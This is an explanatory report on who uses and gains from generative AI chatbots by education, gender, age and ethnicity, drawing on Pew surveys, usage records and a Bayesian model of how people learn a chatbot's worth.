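# Who Gains from Generative AI: Differences by Education, Gender, Age and Ethnicity

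## What the divides are and how they are measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request. Most people use it through a chatbot, a program that answers questions typed in ordinary language. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Researchers in economics, sociology and information systems have since studied whether generative AI benefits people equally across education, gender, age and ethnicity. They disagree, partly because they measure different benefits.

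A poll that asks whether people have ever used a chatbot counts both someone who gave up after one try and someone who uses it most days as users. Suppose two people ask the same free chatbot about a confusing letter from their landlord, and both get a vague and partly wrong answer. One decides the chatbot is useless and never returns. The other pastes in the whole letter, asks again, gets an explanation good enough to act on, and a month later uses the chatbot most days.

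### Three layers

The phrase "digital divide" spread in the 1990s, when the concern was who had a computer and an internet connection. Eszter Hargittai, then a sociologist at Princeton, thought this distinction was too crude when most Americans were getting online. For *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), she recruited a random sample of 54 internet users in a New Jersey county and asked them to find five things online, including tax forms and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. She measured skill by whether they succeeded and how long they took. Half the participants found all five, taking between two and a half minutes and half an hour in total. Only 61 percent found the candidate comparison, though there was no time limit. The sample was small. It was also better educated than internet users overall, so the study probably understates differences by education.

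*The Digital Divide* (Dewan and Riggins, 2005) built this distinction into a framework for the whole field, with one divide in access and another in the ability to use a technology among people who already have it. Dewan and Riggins expected ability to matter more as access spread, and noted that the cycle starts again with each new technology. *Conceptualizing and Testing a Social Cognitive Model of the Digital Divide* (Wei and colleagues, 2011) added a third divide in outcomes, such as what people learn or produce, and tested a model of all three on more than 4,000 students in Singapore. Computers at school raised every student's confidence in using them, but a knowledge gap remained between students with and without a computer at home.

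An access divide is a difference between groups in whether people can use a technology and whether they do, since some people who could use it choose not to. A capability divide is a difference in how well people can use the technology once they have it. An outcome divide is a difference in what they gain from it, such as time, performance or pay.

*Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to chatbots, using Americans' browsing records from ChatGPT's first six months, and adds two narrower divides. The learning divide, which belongs to the capability layer, is a difference in how fast people's belief about a chatbot's usefulness approaches its true usefulness to them. Suppose a chatbot would save two groups of clerks the same 20 minutes a day. There is a learning divide if, after ten tries, one group has worked this out while the other still thinks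 it would save five minutes.

People are slow to learn a tool's worth because each use gives only rough evidence of it. Ma and colleagues call this evidence a signal. Any single signal can mislead, because a good tool sometimes gives a bad answer. Signal variance is how noisy a person's signals are, and the larger it is, the less they learn from each use. Someone who underrates a tool may stop using it and so never get the experience that would correct the belief. Ma and colleagues call this a belief trap, and the tenant who quit after one bad answer is in one.

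The utility divide is the difference in how much users gain from each use of the tool. An office worker who drafts letters all day will probably gain more from a typical use than a roofer will. Economists measure part of this divide with occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) could speed up. Ma and colleagues place the utility divide in the outcome layer, but it fits there only loosely. They argue that people who phrase requests better get more from each one, so the divide also depends on skill.

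Wei and colleagues described access as shaping capability, and capability as shaping outcomes. With chatbots, capability can also shape access, because a person who has access but doesn't learn to use the chatbot well may stop using it. A pollster who asks about weekly use a year later will record this as a gap in access, although it began with a difference in learning.

### Gain per use and gain in total

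A group can get more out of each use and still gain less overall. For an average member of a group,

total gain = share of people who use the tool × uses per user × gain per use.

Suppose 60 percent of one group use a chatbot 40 times a month each and save 3 minutes per use. Averaged over the whole group, including non-users, that is 72 minutes a month per person. If 30 percent of another group use it 20 times a month each and save 5 minutes per use, the average is 30 minutes. The second group saves two-thirds more time per use but less than half as much per person.

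The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Ma and colleagues estimated that people without any college education gained more from each use of ChatGPT than people with some, but were less likely to use it and slower to learn how useful it was. Researchers can observe gain per use only among people who kept using the tool, so they have to infer what the tenant who quit would have gained.

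### Will AI favour the educated or level them?

Past experience with office technology suggests that the educated will gain most from generative AI. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, followed the wages and numbers of American workers from 1940 to 1996 and found strong, persistent growth in demand for college graduates relative to everyone else. In an earlier version, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) suggested that the spread of computers might explain as much as 30 to 50 percent of the acceleration in demand for more-skilled workers since 1970. Computers were good at tasks that follow explicit rules, so they took over much clerical and production work. They also made information easier to get, which helped the people whose job was to decide what to do with it. On this view, chatbots will also favor the educated, because schooling teaches people to ask good questions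 and spot bad answers.

Autor (2024), one of the same economists, expected the opposite. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, he argued that AI reverses what computers did. Because it learns from examples instead of following rules, it can support the kind of judgment that doctors, lawyers and programmers are paid for, and help workers without their training exercise some of it. He cited early experiments in which the weakest workers gained most. In one of them, the least effective writers did about as well with ChatGPT as the median writer did without it.

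Autor says this is a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. He thinks AI helps people who already have a foundation to build on, a condition that people who quote him in support of levelling tend to omit. He compares AI to a video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful to someone who knows how to handle high voltage and dangerous to someone who doesn't. If he is right, levelling could reach nurses and technicians but largely miss people with little training of any kind.

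The dispute is about whether a chatbot supplies what less educated people lack, and whether using it well requires the same thing. Both can be true. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Argentina in which AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated adults, though the more educated still used it somewhat better.

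Narrower gaps in performance would not guarantee narrower gaps in pay either. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the example of the pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds. That reading once required a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse. The device makes the technician more valuable but the others' expertise less scarce, so some workers gain and others lose.

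### Gains and gaps

"Who gains more" can mean several things. Suppose two people need to understand a clause in a contract, which would take either of them 60 minutes without any tool. With a search engine, the one who went to college needs 20 minutes and the one who didn't needs 45. With a chatbot, they need 15 and 20 minutes respectively.

Compared with having no tool, the chatbot saves the college graduate 45 minutes and the other person 40, so the graduate's absolute gain is larger. Compared with the search engine they would really have used, it saves the graduate 5 minutes and the other person 25. The gap between them shrinks from 25 minutes with search to 5 with the chatbot, and the graduate is still faster. Ma and colleagues measure per-use utility, the benefit of one use, against a search engine. They suggest that people with some college education gained less by that measure because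 search already served them well. Their result on education therefore can't show that less educated people get better results from ChatGPT in absolute terms.

When researchers grade written work, they usually report gains and gaps in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are that allows comparison across studies. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.5 SD puts the average member of the higher-scoring group above about 69 percent of the other group.

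Gaps in the share of people who use something raise another problem. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of American adults in each age group who had ever used ChatGPT. The last three columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Gap in percentage points | Users: young share ÷ old share | Non-users: old share ÷ young share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
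| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the gap between younger and older adults' use of ChatGPT grew by 19 percentage points in Pew's surveys, while the ratio of their shares fell from about 8 to about 6. The ratio fell because the share of users grew 2.5-fold among older adults and less than twofold among younger ones. The gap still widened, since the younger group's share rose by 25 points and the older group's by 6. A report could therefore cite Pew accurately for either a narrowing or a widening divide. The ratio also widens if it compares non-users, as older adults were 1.4 times as likely as younger ones never to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2.1 times as likely in 2025. Ratios based on very small shares are also imprecise, because a share rounded to 4 percent could be 3.5 or 4.4. By 2026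 the shares were 61 percent for younger adults and 19 percent for older adults, which narrows the gap on all these measures, but Pew had changed its question, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Health researchers have also argued for years over whether to measure inequality with differences or ratios. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on how evenly health services reach mothers and children, treats the two as complementary. Harper, King and Young (2013) write in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* that few empirical studies present both.

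AI can also narrow a gap at first and then widen it as the technology improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of generative AI at work. The gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed in seven and widened in three. Benzell and Myers's explanation starts from jobs with more than one task. Suppose output is the square root of a worker's skill at one task times their skill at another. A strong worker with skills of 4 and 4 produces 4, a weak one with 1 and 1 produces 1, and the gap is 3. If both can use an AI that performs the first task at level 4, the strong worker gains nothing and the weak one produces 2, so the gap falls to 2. If the AI improves to level 16, both use it, and the strong worker produces 8 and the weak one 4. The gap is then 4, wider than it was without AI, because the strong worker is still better at the second task,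 which the AI cannot do.

This result depends on the same person being better at both tasks. If the stronger worker is worse than the other at the task AI takes over, the stronger worker benefits first and the gap initially widens. Benzell and Myers also assume that workers know how good the tool is and use it exactly when it outperforms them, which isn't true of anyone in a belief trap.

### What each kind of study can show

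Surveys measure who uses chatbots and how often, but they depend on memory and question wording. Usage records replace memory with logged visits, but neither method measures how much a visit helped. Ma and colleagues fitted a formal model of learning to browsing records to separate people who gain little from people who learn slowly. They infer the benefit from how often people choose ChatGPT over a search engine, assuming that people pick whichever they believe serves them better. Simulations run such a model under other conditions, for instance with training on offer, and can be no better than the model. Randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets the tool, give the cleanest estimate of its effect, but on a task the researchers chose and usually over a period too short for many people to stop using the tool. Cruces and colleagues point out that experiments inside firms also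 reveal little about education, because employers have already hired people of similar schooling. Researchers who test the chatbots directly, by varying who seems to be asking, can detect worse answers for some groups but not how much those answers harm anyone. Trials of training can show whether help narrows a gap, but the result depends on take-up, the share of people offered a tool who use it. When take-up is low, the average effect on everyone offered the tool looks small even if the tool works. Records from homes and workplaces cover the time and pay that people ultimately care about, but early users differ from everyone else in ways that would affect their pay with or without a chatbot.

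## Who uses chatbots: surveys and usage records

Chatbot use is easier to measure than what people gain from it. The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. Pew recruits respondents by writing to a random sample of home addresses, then weights their answers to match the adult population on characteristics including age, education, ethnicity and internet use. Forty-nine percent said they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24 percent use one at least once a day.

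### Age, income and ethnicity

The table gives the share of each group who use chatbots and the share who told Pew they had heard nothing at all about them. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share who use chatbots among people who had heard at least a little about them. It gives a rough idea of how much of a gap between groups comes from people not having heard of chatbots.

| Group | Use chatbots | Have heard nothing about them | Users among those who have heard of them |
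|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 5% | 69% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 7% | 66% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 11% | 47% |
| Ages 65+ | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 20% | 51% |
| Middle income | 49% | 10% | 54% |
| Upper income | 66% | 4% | 69% |
| Asian | 70% | 5% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 16% | 58% |
| Black | 49% | 17% | 59% |
| White | 46% | 13% | 53% |
| Men | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Women | 47% | 15% | 55% |

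Among Americans, chatbot use varies most by age. Adults under 30 are almost three times as likely as those 65 and over to use a chatbot, a gap of 43 percentage points. Three in ten of the oldest group had heard nothing about chatbots, but this explains only a small part of the gap, which is still 36 points among people who had heard of them. People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the under-30s, but use drops sharply from age 50.

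The gap between lower- and upper-income adults is 25 points, or 18 among people who had heard of chatbots. For a household of three, lower income means below about $51,900 and upper income means above about $155,600. ChatGPT has a free version, so price probably explains little of the gap. Richer people are also more likely to have degrees and desk jobs, and these figures don't separate the effects of income, schooling and work.

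About half of Asian adults use a chatbot daily, compared with a quarter or less of Hispanic, Black and White adults. The gap remains after Pew accounts for gender, age, income and education. The sample included only 554 Asian adults, which gives a margin of error of 5.6 points. Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so the figures describe English-speaking Asian Americans and could be quite different for the rest.

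Hispanic and Black adults use chatbots at about the same rate as White adults, since the three-point difference is within the margins of error for the Hispanic and Black samples. But White Americans are older on average, which lowers their figure, so a comparison of people of the same age might show a larger gap.

### Men and women

In the same survey, 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women use chatbots, a difference that could be due to chance. In August 2024 men were ahead by 11 percentage points. The remaining gap may exist because more women than men had heard nothing about chatbots. Among people who had heard of them, men and women were equally likely to use them.

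Part of the change since 2024 may come from a change in Pew's question. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, but only asked those who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted everyone else as non-users. In 2026 it asked all respondents whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up would truthfully say yes to the first question and no to the second. Overall use rose from 33 to 49 percent despite the stricter wording, so the true rise is probably larger. The effect on the gender gap is less clear. If more men than women tried a chatbot early and dropped it, the new wording would remove more men from the count, and the gap would shrink even if nobody's habits had changed. This could explain some of the eight-point fall in the gap, but probably not all of it.

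Men still use chatbots more often. Twenty-seven percent of men and 20 percent of women use one daily. Thirty-five percent of men and 25 percent of women say chatbots help their productivity, and 22 percent of men and 15 percent of women are extremely or very confident using them. These are shares of all adults. Dividing by the share of each sex who use chatbots gives approximate figures for users alone:

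| Among users | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot daily | 54% | 43% |
| Say it helps their productivity | 70% | 53% |
| Extremely or very confident using one | 44% | 32% |

The productivity and confidence figures are people's own opinions. Pew asked people to rate themselves, and men may do so more generously, whereas Hargittai set people tasks online and timed them. The productivity figures also don't show that men gain more per use. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has more chances to benefit from it, so a man and a woman who gain the same from each use could still answer differently.

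Men and women also differ in which chatbots they use. According to Pew Research Center, 44 percent of men and 44 percent of women use ChatGPT, but men lead on Google's Gemini (29 percent to 20), Microsoft's Copilot (22 to 13) and Anthropic's Claude (9 to 4). A study of ChatGPT alone will therefore understate the gender gap across all chatbots.

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, combined a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with web browsing records. Women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the desktop records showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it. Among people who had, men spent 4.6 percent of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9 percent.

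The survey and the records could disagree because women forget or discount occasional use, or because men exaggerate theirs. The desktop records also leave out phones, and a real difference may fail a significance test if the sample is small. The browsing-time figures are shares of each person's total, so if women spent more hours online overall, the gap in minutes would be smaller than the gap in shares.

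Men and women differ more in how much they use chatbots than in whether they use them. In Pew's survey, men are 6 percent more likely than women to use a chatbot and 35 percent more likely to use one daily. In the Shorenstein Center's records, male users spend a 59 percent larger share of their browsing time on AI than female users do. If men and women gained equally from each use, men would gain more in total, even though nearly as many women as men use chatbots.

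### The gender gap across countries

*A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of men and women, in which Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning pooled surveys from 76 sources covering more than 100 countries. An earlier version, *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* by Otis, Cranney and colleagues, combined 16 studies of 100,000 people in 26 countries.

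In the surveys that covered both sexes, with about 319,000 respondents in total, 47.8 percent of the men and 39.3 percent of the women used generative AI. The 22 percent in Ethier's title means that men were 22 percent more likely than women to use it. The press can also report the same result as women being 18 percent less likely than men to use it, or as a gap of 8.5 percentage points.

The relative gender gap narrowed over time but has stayed at around 16 percent since early 2025. Cranney, Delecourt and Koning also looked at traffic to the ten most-visited AI tools and found that women spent less time in them than men did, and that this gap was widening for the most advanced products.

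The 16 percent gap is larger than the 6 percent gap in Pew's survey. Sampling error could account for much of the difference, since Pew's margin of error allows a gap of up to about 13 percent. The United States may also be more equal than the average country. Pooling 76 sources reduces random error but doesn't remove errors the surveys share. If women everywhere tend to under-report their use, for example, that error will remain in the pooled estimate.

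### Account records and first names

OpenAI can count its users without a survey, but it doesn't record their gender. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) inferred it from first names in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. They compared the names of a random sample of more than 1.1 million users worldwide with public lists of how often men and women have each name, and left out names that were ambiguous or missing from the lists. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80 percent of the active users they could classify had typically masculine names.

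The share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025, according to OpenAI's study summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share was still over half in the first quarter of that year. These records are consistent with the survey finding that American men and women are equally likely to use ChatGPT.

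Gender parity in the worldwide total is an average over countries that differ widely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where usage leans most towards feminine names. Usage leans most towards masculine names in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. In a separate report on India, OpenAI found a gender gap that was only beginning to narrow.

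Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cautioned that names can indicate broad trends but don't measure usage by gender accurately. If the name lists misclassify men and women equally often, the errors move the estimated share of women towards 50 percent. Suppose 40 percent of users are women and the lists get one name in ten wrong for each sex. The estimate will then be 42 percent, because 36 of the 40 women and 6 of the 60 men are counted as women. Such errors make a gap look smaller than it is, but they can't turn a male majority into a female one or produce a rise from 37 to 52 percent.

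Leaving out users whose names can't be classified could bias the comparison more, because people with rare or ambiguous names may use ChatGPT differently. OpenAI drops a country from its comparison when it can classify fewer than half of the active users there.

The records also omit some kinds of use in which men may lead. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage themselves. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Men in Pew's survey were somewhat more likely than women to use chatbots for work. The headline figure counts people active in a given week, so someone who sends one message counts the same as someone who sends a hundred.

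Usage records are more reliable on age, because some users state it when they register. In the data that Chatterji and colleagues studied, users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 percent of the messages from adults who gave their age. Pew, however, found Americans in their thirties and forties almost as likely to use chatbots as those under 30. Both findings can be true if young users send far more messages each. The world's population is also younger than America's, and young people may be more willing to give their age, which could explain part of the difference.

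Young people use chatbots heavily, but only about 23 percent of messages from users under 26 were about work. The share rose with age, except among users 66 and over, where it was 16 percent. Schoolwork counts as non-work here, which probably explains part of the difference between age groups. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI found that people under 35 still sent the most messages, but people over 35 were gaining share.

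### Education

Pew's tables break down use by age, income, ethnicity, gender and party, but not by education. Other American surveys show a wide gap between education levels. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites Census figures in which 75 percent of people with a bachelor's degree had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 33 percent of people without a high school diploma. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, describes a 2025 survey by Alikhani, Harris and Patnaik in which 67 percent of people with at least a bachelor's degree used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 46 percent of high school graduates.

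The gap is 42 points in the first comparison and 21 in the second, but the second counts only personal use, and its least-educated group has more education than the first's. Neither comparison controls for age. Older Americans are less likely to have degrees and less likely to use chatbots, so age explains some of the apparent effect of education.

Frequent use divides people at a different level of education. In a survey reported by The EDU Ledger, an education news site, 20 percent of people with at least a bachelor's degree used AI daily for personal purposes, as did 21 percent of people with some college or an associate's degree (a two-year qualification). Only 8 percent of high school graduates and 8 percent of people without a diploma did. Attending college seems to matter more than earning a bachelor's degree. The differences in learning and benefit that Ma and colleagues found were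 also between people with some college education and people with none.

Chatterji and colleagues found that using chatbots for work was more common among educated users in highly paid professional occupations. In a poll of American and British workers cited by Bailey, more than 60 percent of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16 percent of lower earners. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports on quarterly surveys of Americans that began in August 2024, and a public tracker breaks down the results by industry and occupation. According to Chatterji and colleagues, the earliest results also showed more frequent use among young people, men and people with higher education.

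*Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares generative AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the same countries when it was about as common. The education gap was 27.6 points smaller for generative AI. Populations now have a different mix of education levels, and matching on that mix as well, which was possible in seven or eight countries, cut the difference to 10 or 11 points.

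So the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The internet also spread relatively late in the 16 countries, and the comparison covers only whether people used the technology, not how much or how well. The internet's education gap was very wide at that stage, so a gap smaller than that can still be large.

### Searches by county

Before surveys of chatbot use were common, Microsoft researchers Daepp and Counts (2024) used web searches to see where interest in ChatGPT was highest. For *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, they calculated the share of each county's Bing searches between December 2022 and May 2023 that were for ChatGPT, and compared these shares with census data on the county's residents.

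The median rate was about 6.2 searches for ChatGPT per 10,000. The rate was 7.7 in the tenth of counties with the most college graduates and 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest. Searches were most common in Washington and California and least common along the Gulf Coast and in Appalachia.

Graduates tend to live in cities with high incomes and technology jobs, so Daepp and Counts fitted a statistical model to 2,397 counties to separate these factors. With income, ethnicity, industry and the model's other factors held constant, a county one standard deviation higher in its share of college graduates had about 1.4 times the rate of searches, a much larger difference than for any other factor.

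Other differences mostly shrank once the model included education. When counties were compared on ethnicity alone, a county one standard deviation higher in its share of Asian residents had 1.28 times the rate of searches, but only 1.06 times with education held constant. Richer counties searched more in a model without education, but slightly less when education was included. This suggests some of the income gap in Pew's survey may be due to education, though the county figures can't prove it.

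County averages don't show which residents are doing the searching. In a county with a large university, for example, many residents over 25 have degrees, so the county counts as highly educated, but most of the searches could come from students who have yet to graduate. The data would look the same if the professors did the searching. Daepp and Counts point out that their result agrees with an early Pew poll of individuals, in which people with postgraduate degrees were almost twice as likely to have heard of ChatGPT as those with a high school education or less.

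Searches for ChatGPT capture discovery better than habit, since someone who uses it every day probably goes straight to the site. Daepp and Counts think search data therefore underestimate the gap between areas, because people in the keenest areas would stop searching first. Bing's users may also differ from other people. When they repeated the analysis with Google's figures for 198 metropolitan areas, they found a similar effect of education, with 1.33 times the search rate for each standard deviation increase. The published version, *The Emerging Generative Artificial Intelligence Divide in the United States* (Daepp and Counts, 2025), still reports education as the strongest positive predictor.

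### Why people stay away

Half of American adults don't use chatbots, and Pew asked them about five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

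Few non-users expect to start using a chatbot in the next 12 months. Five percent think it highly likely, 16 percent somewhat likely and 40 percent not at all likely. If everyone in the first two groups started and no current users stopped, the share of users would rise from 49 to about 60 percent.

Surveys record what non-users believe about chatbots, but not whether those beliefs are right. Non-users who say they aren't interested may be right that chatbots have little to offer them, for example if they are retired and have no forms to fill in. But someone in a belief trap would give the same answer, because people who underrate a tool aren't interested in it. Distrust of accuracy is also ambiguous, since it could come from a fair trial, one unlucky try or the news.

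Privacy worries are too common to separate chatbot users cleanly from non-users. Seventy-one percent of adults told Pew that AI will make their personal information less secure. Only 51 percent don't use chatbots, so at least two in five users must share that view.

### Reasons for the gender gap

Researchers have offered several explanations for why women use AI less, and the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the gap.

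Unequal access alone does not seem to explain the gender gap in generative AI use. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports that the first version of the pooled study included research in Kenya in which the gap remained after men and women had equal access.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that differences between men's and women's jobs explained essentially none of the gender gap in AI use at work. In a 2024 survey of workers in 35 European countries, men were 4.1 percentage points more likely than women to use AI at work. The gap was 4.4 points when the comparison also accounted for occupation, computer use and the content of people's work. It was largest among workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI. The paper cites later research that found much smaller differences by late 2025, and suggests that women may have been slower to start.

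In a Pew survey, 48 percent of men and 38 percent of women said they had heard a lot about chatbots. Men who use chatbots are also more confident with them than women who do, but people gain confidence by using a tool, so this gap may result from the gap in use. The Shorenstein Center found that employed women were less likely than men to report AI training, mentorship or encouragement from their employer, and that both men and women with such support used AI more. But employers may be encouraging people who were already keen to use it.

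Women are also more pessimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 33 percent of women expected AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, and 17 percent for the better, while men split almost evenly. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), the gap between men and women in frequent use at work was 24.6 points among young people who saw AI as a threat to mental health. It was 15 points among those worried about jobs, 11 among those worried about the climate, and close to zero among people optimistic about AI's effect on society or on themselves.

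That pattern fits the idea that worry deters women more than men, but it doesn't show how much of the overall gap worry explains. That also depends on how many women hold each worry, and some people may have become optimistic because they used AI and liked it. Between the study's 2023 and 2024 surveys, frequent personal use rose from 9.7 to 14.7 percent among women and from 14.3 to 20.4 percent among men. The gap grew from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points, but the ratio of men's use to women's fell because women's use grew proportionally faster, as with age in Pew's surveys.

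Young adults are the most pessimistic Americans about AI and also the most likely to use it. Forty-eight percent of adults under 30 told Pew that AI will harm society, against 35 percent of those 65 and over. Pessimism alone therefore doesn't keep people from using chatbots, so if it deters women, some other factor must also be involved. One possibility is how others react to women who use AI. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which the same AI-assisted résumé raised doubts about competence twice as often under a woman's name. Another possibility is that some people have considered chatbots and decided against them. Danish researchers, whose work the Phoenix Center summarizes, found that telling workers what AI could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it.

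## A model of how people learn what a chatbot is worth

People who try ChatGPT and rarely go back may have judged it correctly, or they may be in a belief trap. Ma and colleagues built their model to distinguish the two cases. In the model, a person chooses between ChatGPT and a search engine for each question, and her opinion of ChatGPT changes as she uses it.

### Choosing between two tools

Suppose a woman wants to know whether her landlord can keep her deposit. In the model, she picks the tool she expects to serve her better, a search engine or ChatGPT. Search engines have been around for decades, so Ma and colleagues assume that she knows what one is worth to her, c, and no longer revises that opinion. ChatGPT is new to her, so she has only a belief about its worth, B, which can be wrong.

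Her choice also depends on circumstances that no researcher can see, such as which browser tab is already open. Ma and colleagues treat these as random, and a standard assumption about how they vary leads to this formula:

chance of choosing ChatGPT = e^B ÷ (e^B + e^c)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and only the difference between B and c affects the result. If the two tools seem equally good, she picks ChatGPT half the time. If ChatGPT seems better by 1, she picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it seems better by 2, 88 percent. The scale measures only how strongly she prefers one tool to the other, so it has no unit such as minutes or dollars.

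### Learning from use

Before she first uses ChatGPT, her belief about its worth is 0. Ma and colleagues measure worth from this point, so a belief of 0 doesn't mean she thinks ChatGPT is worthless. The variance of her belief measures how uncertain she is. Ma and colleagues set it at e^4, or about 55, to start. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 7.4, so a true worth of 7 or −7 wouldn't surprise her. Since a lead of 2 is already a strong preference, she starts with almost no idea what ChatGPT is worth.

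Each use gives her a signal, which equals ChatGPT's true worth to her, v, plus a random error. (The gap between v and c is her per-use utility.) She then averages her earlier belief with her signals, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If V₀ is the starting variance, V the signal variance and n the number of uses, then

new belief = (starting belief ÷ V₀ + sum of signals ÷ V) ÷ (1 ÷ V₀ + n ÷ V)

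This is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, applied to errors that follow a bell curve. Because the starting belief is 0, the formula shortens to

belief after n uses = average signal × n ÷ (n + K), where K = V ÷ V₀

K is the number of uses at which experience weighs as much as the starting belief. If K is 3, her belief is half the average signal after three uses and nine-tenths after 27. If K is 100, she needs 900 uses to reach nine-tenths.

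Clicking on a news article about ChatGPT also gives her a signal. Its variance is the same for everyone.

### Group differences and hidden types

Ma and colleagues let seven characteristics shift a person's true worth, v, and her signal variance, V:

v = α₀ + α₁ × college + α₂ × over 47 + α₃ × aged 35 to 47 + α₄ × male + α₅ × White + α₆ × exposure + α₇ × English

V = e^(γ₀ + γ₁ × college + γ₂ × over 47 + γ₃ × aged 35 to 47 + γ₄ × male + γ₅ × White + γ₆ × exposure + γ₇ × English)

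The first five characteristics equal 1 if they apply to the person and 0 if they don't, and "college" means any college education. Exposure is the person's occupational exposure, and English is the share of their searches that were in English before ChatGPT came out. The α coefficients describe the utility divide and the γ coefficients the learning divide. A negative γ means less noise and so faster learning. The second equation is an exponential, which keeps the variance above zero, so a one-unit increase in a characteristic multiplies the signal variance by e^γ. A γ of −0.5, for example, would cut the variance by 39 percent.

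Two women of the same age, schooling and job can still differ in ways the browsing company didn't record, such as how much they enjoy fiddling with new software. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that users come in two hidden types, each with its own values of c, α₀ and γ₀. They estimate the two sets of values, and the share of users in each type, that best fit the records. The types also allow for a positive or negative link between how much users gain and how fast they learn, even after accounting for the seven characteristics.

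The data strongly supported having more than one type. Ma and colleagues compared versions using BIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. BIC fell by about 3,270 when they went from one type to two, then by about 150 with a third and about 100 with a fourth. Four types scored best, but they kept two because the later gains were small.

They put about 21 percent of users in a type that learns far more slowly and gains more from ChatGPT relative to search, and the other 79 percent in a type that learns quickly. However, their published formula averages over the two types separately for each day of a user's records, although a person's type should stay the same from day to day. If the software did the same, the 21 percent is closer to a share of days than a share of people.

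### How many uses it takes

The published estimates of γ₀ are 5.051 for fast learners and 8.799 for slow learners. They apply to a reference user, a non-White woman under 35 with no college education, for whom all seven characteristics are 0. For a fast learner, K is e^5.051 ÷ e^4, or about 3 uses. For a slow learner, it is e^8.799 ÷ e^4, or about 121. The table shows how much of each learner's belief comes from experience at these values of K.

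| Uses so far | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1% |
| 3 | 51% | 2% |
| 10 | 78% | 8% |
| 30 | 91% | 20% |
| 121 | 98% | 50% |
| 300 | 99% | 71% |

Suppose both women's first signal is −5, a disappointing answer. The fast learner starts out choosing ChatGPT for 35 percent of her questions. Her belief drops from 0 to −1.3, and her chance of picking ChatGPT next time falls to 13 percent. If her second signal is +6, that chance rises to 40 percent. After the same two signals, the slow learner's chance is about 26 percent, the same as when she started.

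The slow learner has more reason to change her mind. ChatGPT's true worth to her is 2.1, against 1.0 for a search engine, so with full knowledge she would use ChatGPT for about three-quarters of her questions. For the fast learner, ChatGPT's true worth is 0.4 and a search engine's is 0.6, and with full knowledge she would use ChatGPT for 44 percent of her questions.

The reference user is also unusual, because an English score of 0 means she never searched in English. At the sample's average score of 0.79, with the other characteristics still at 0, experience counts as much as the starting belief after about 1.6 uses for a fast learner and 67 for a slow one.

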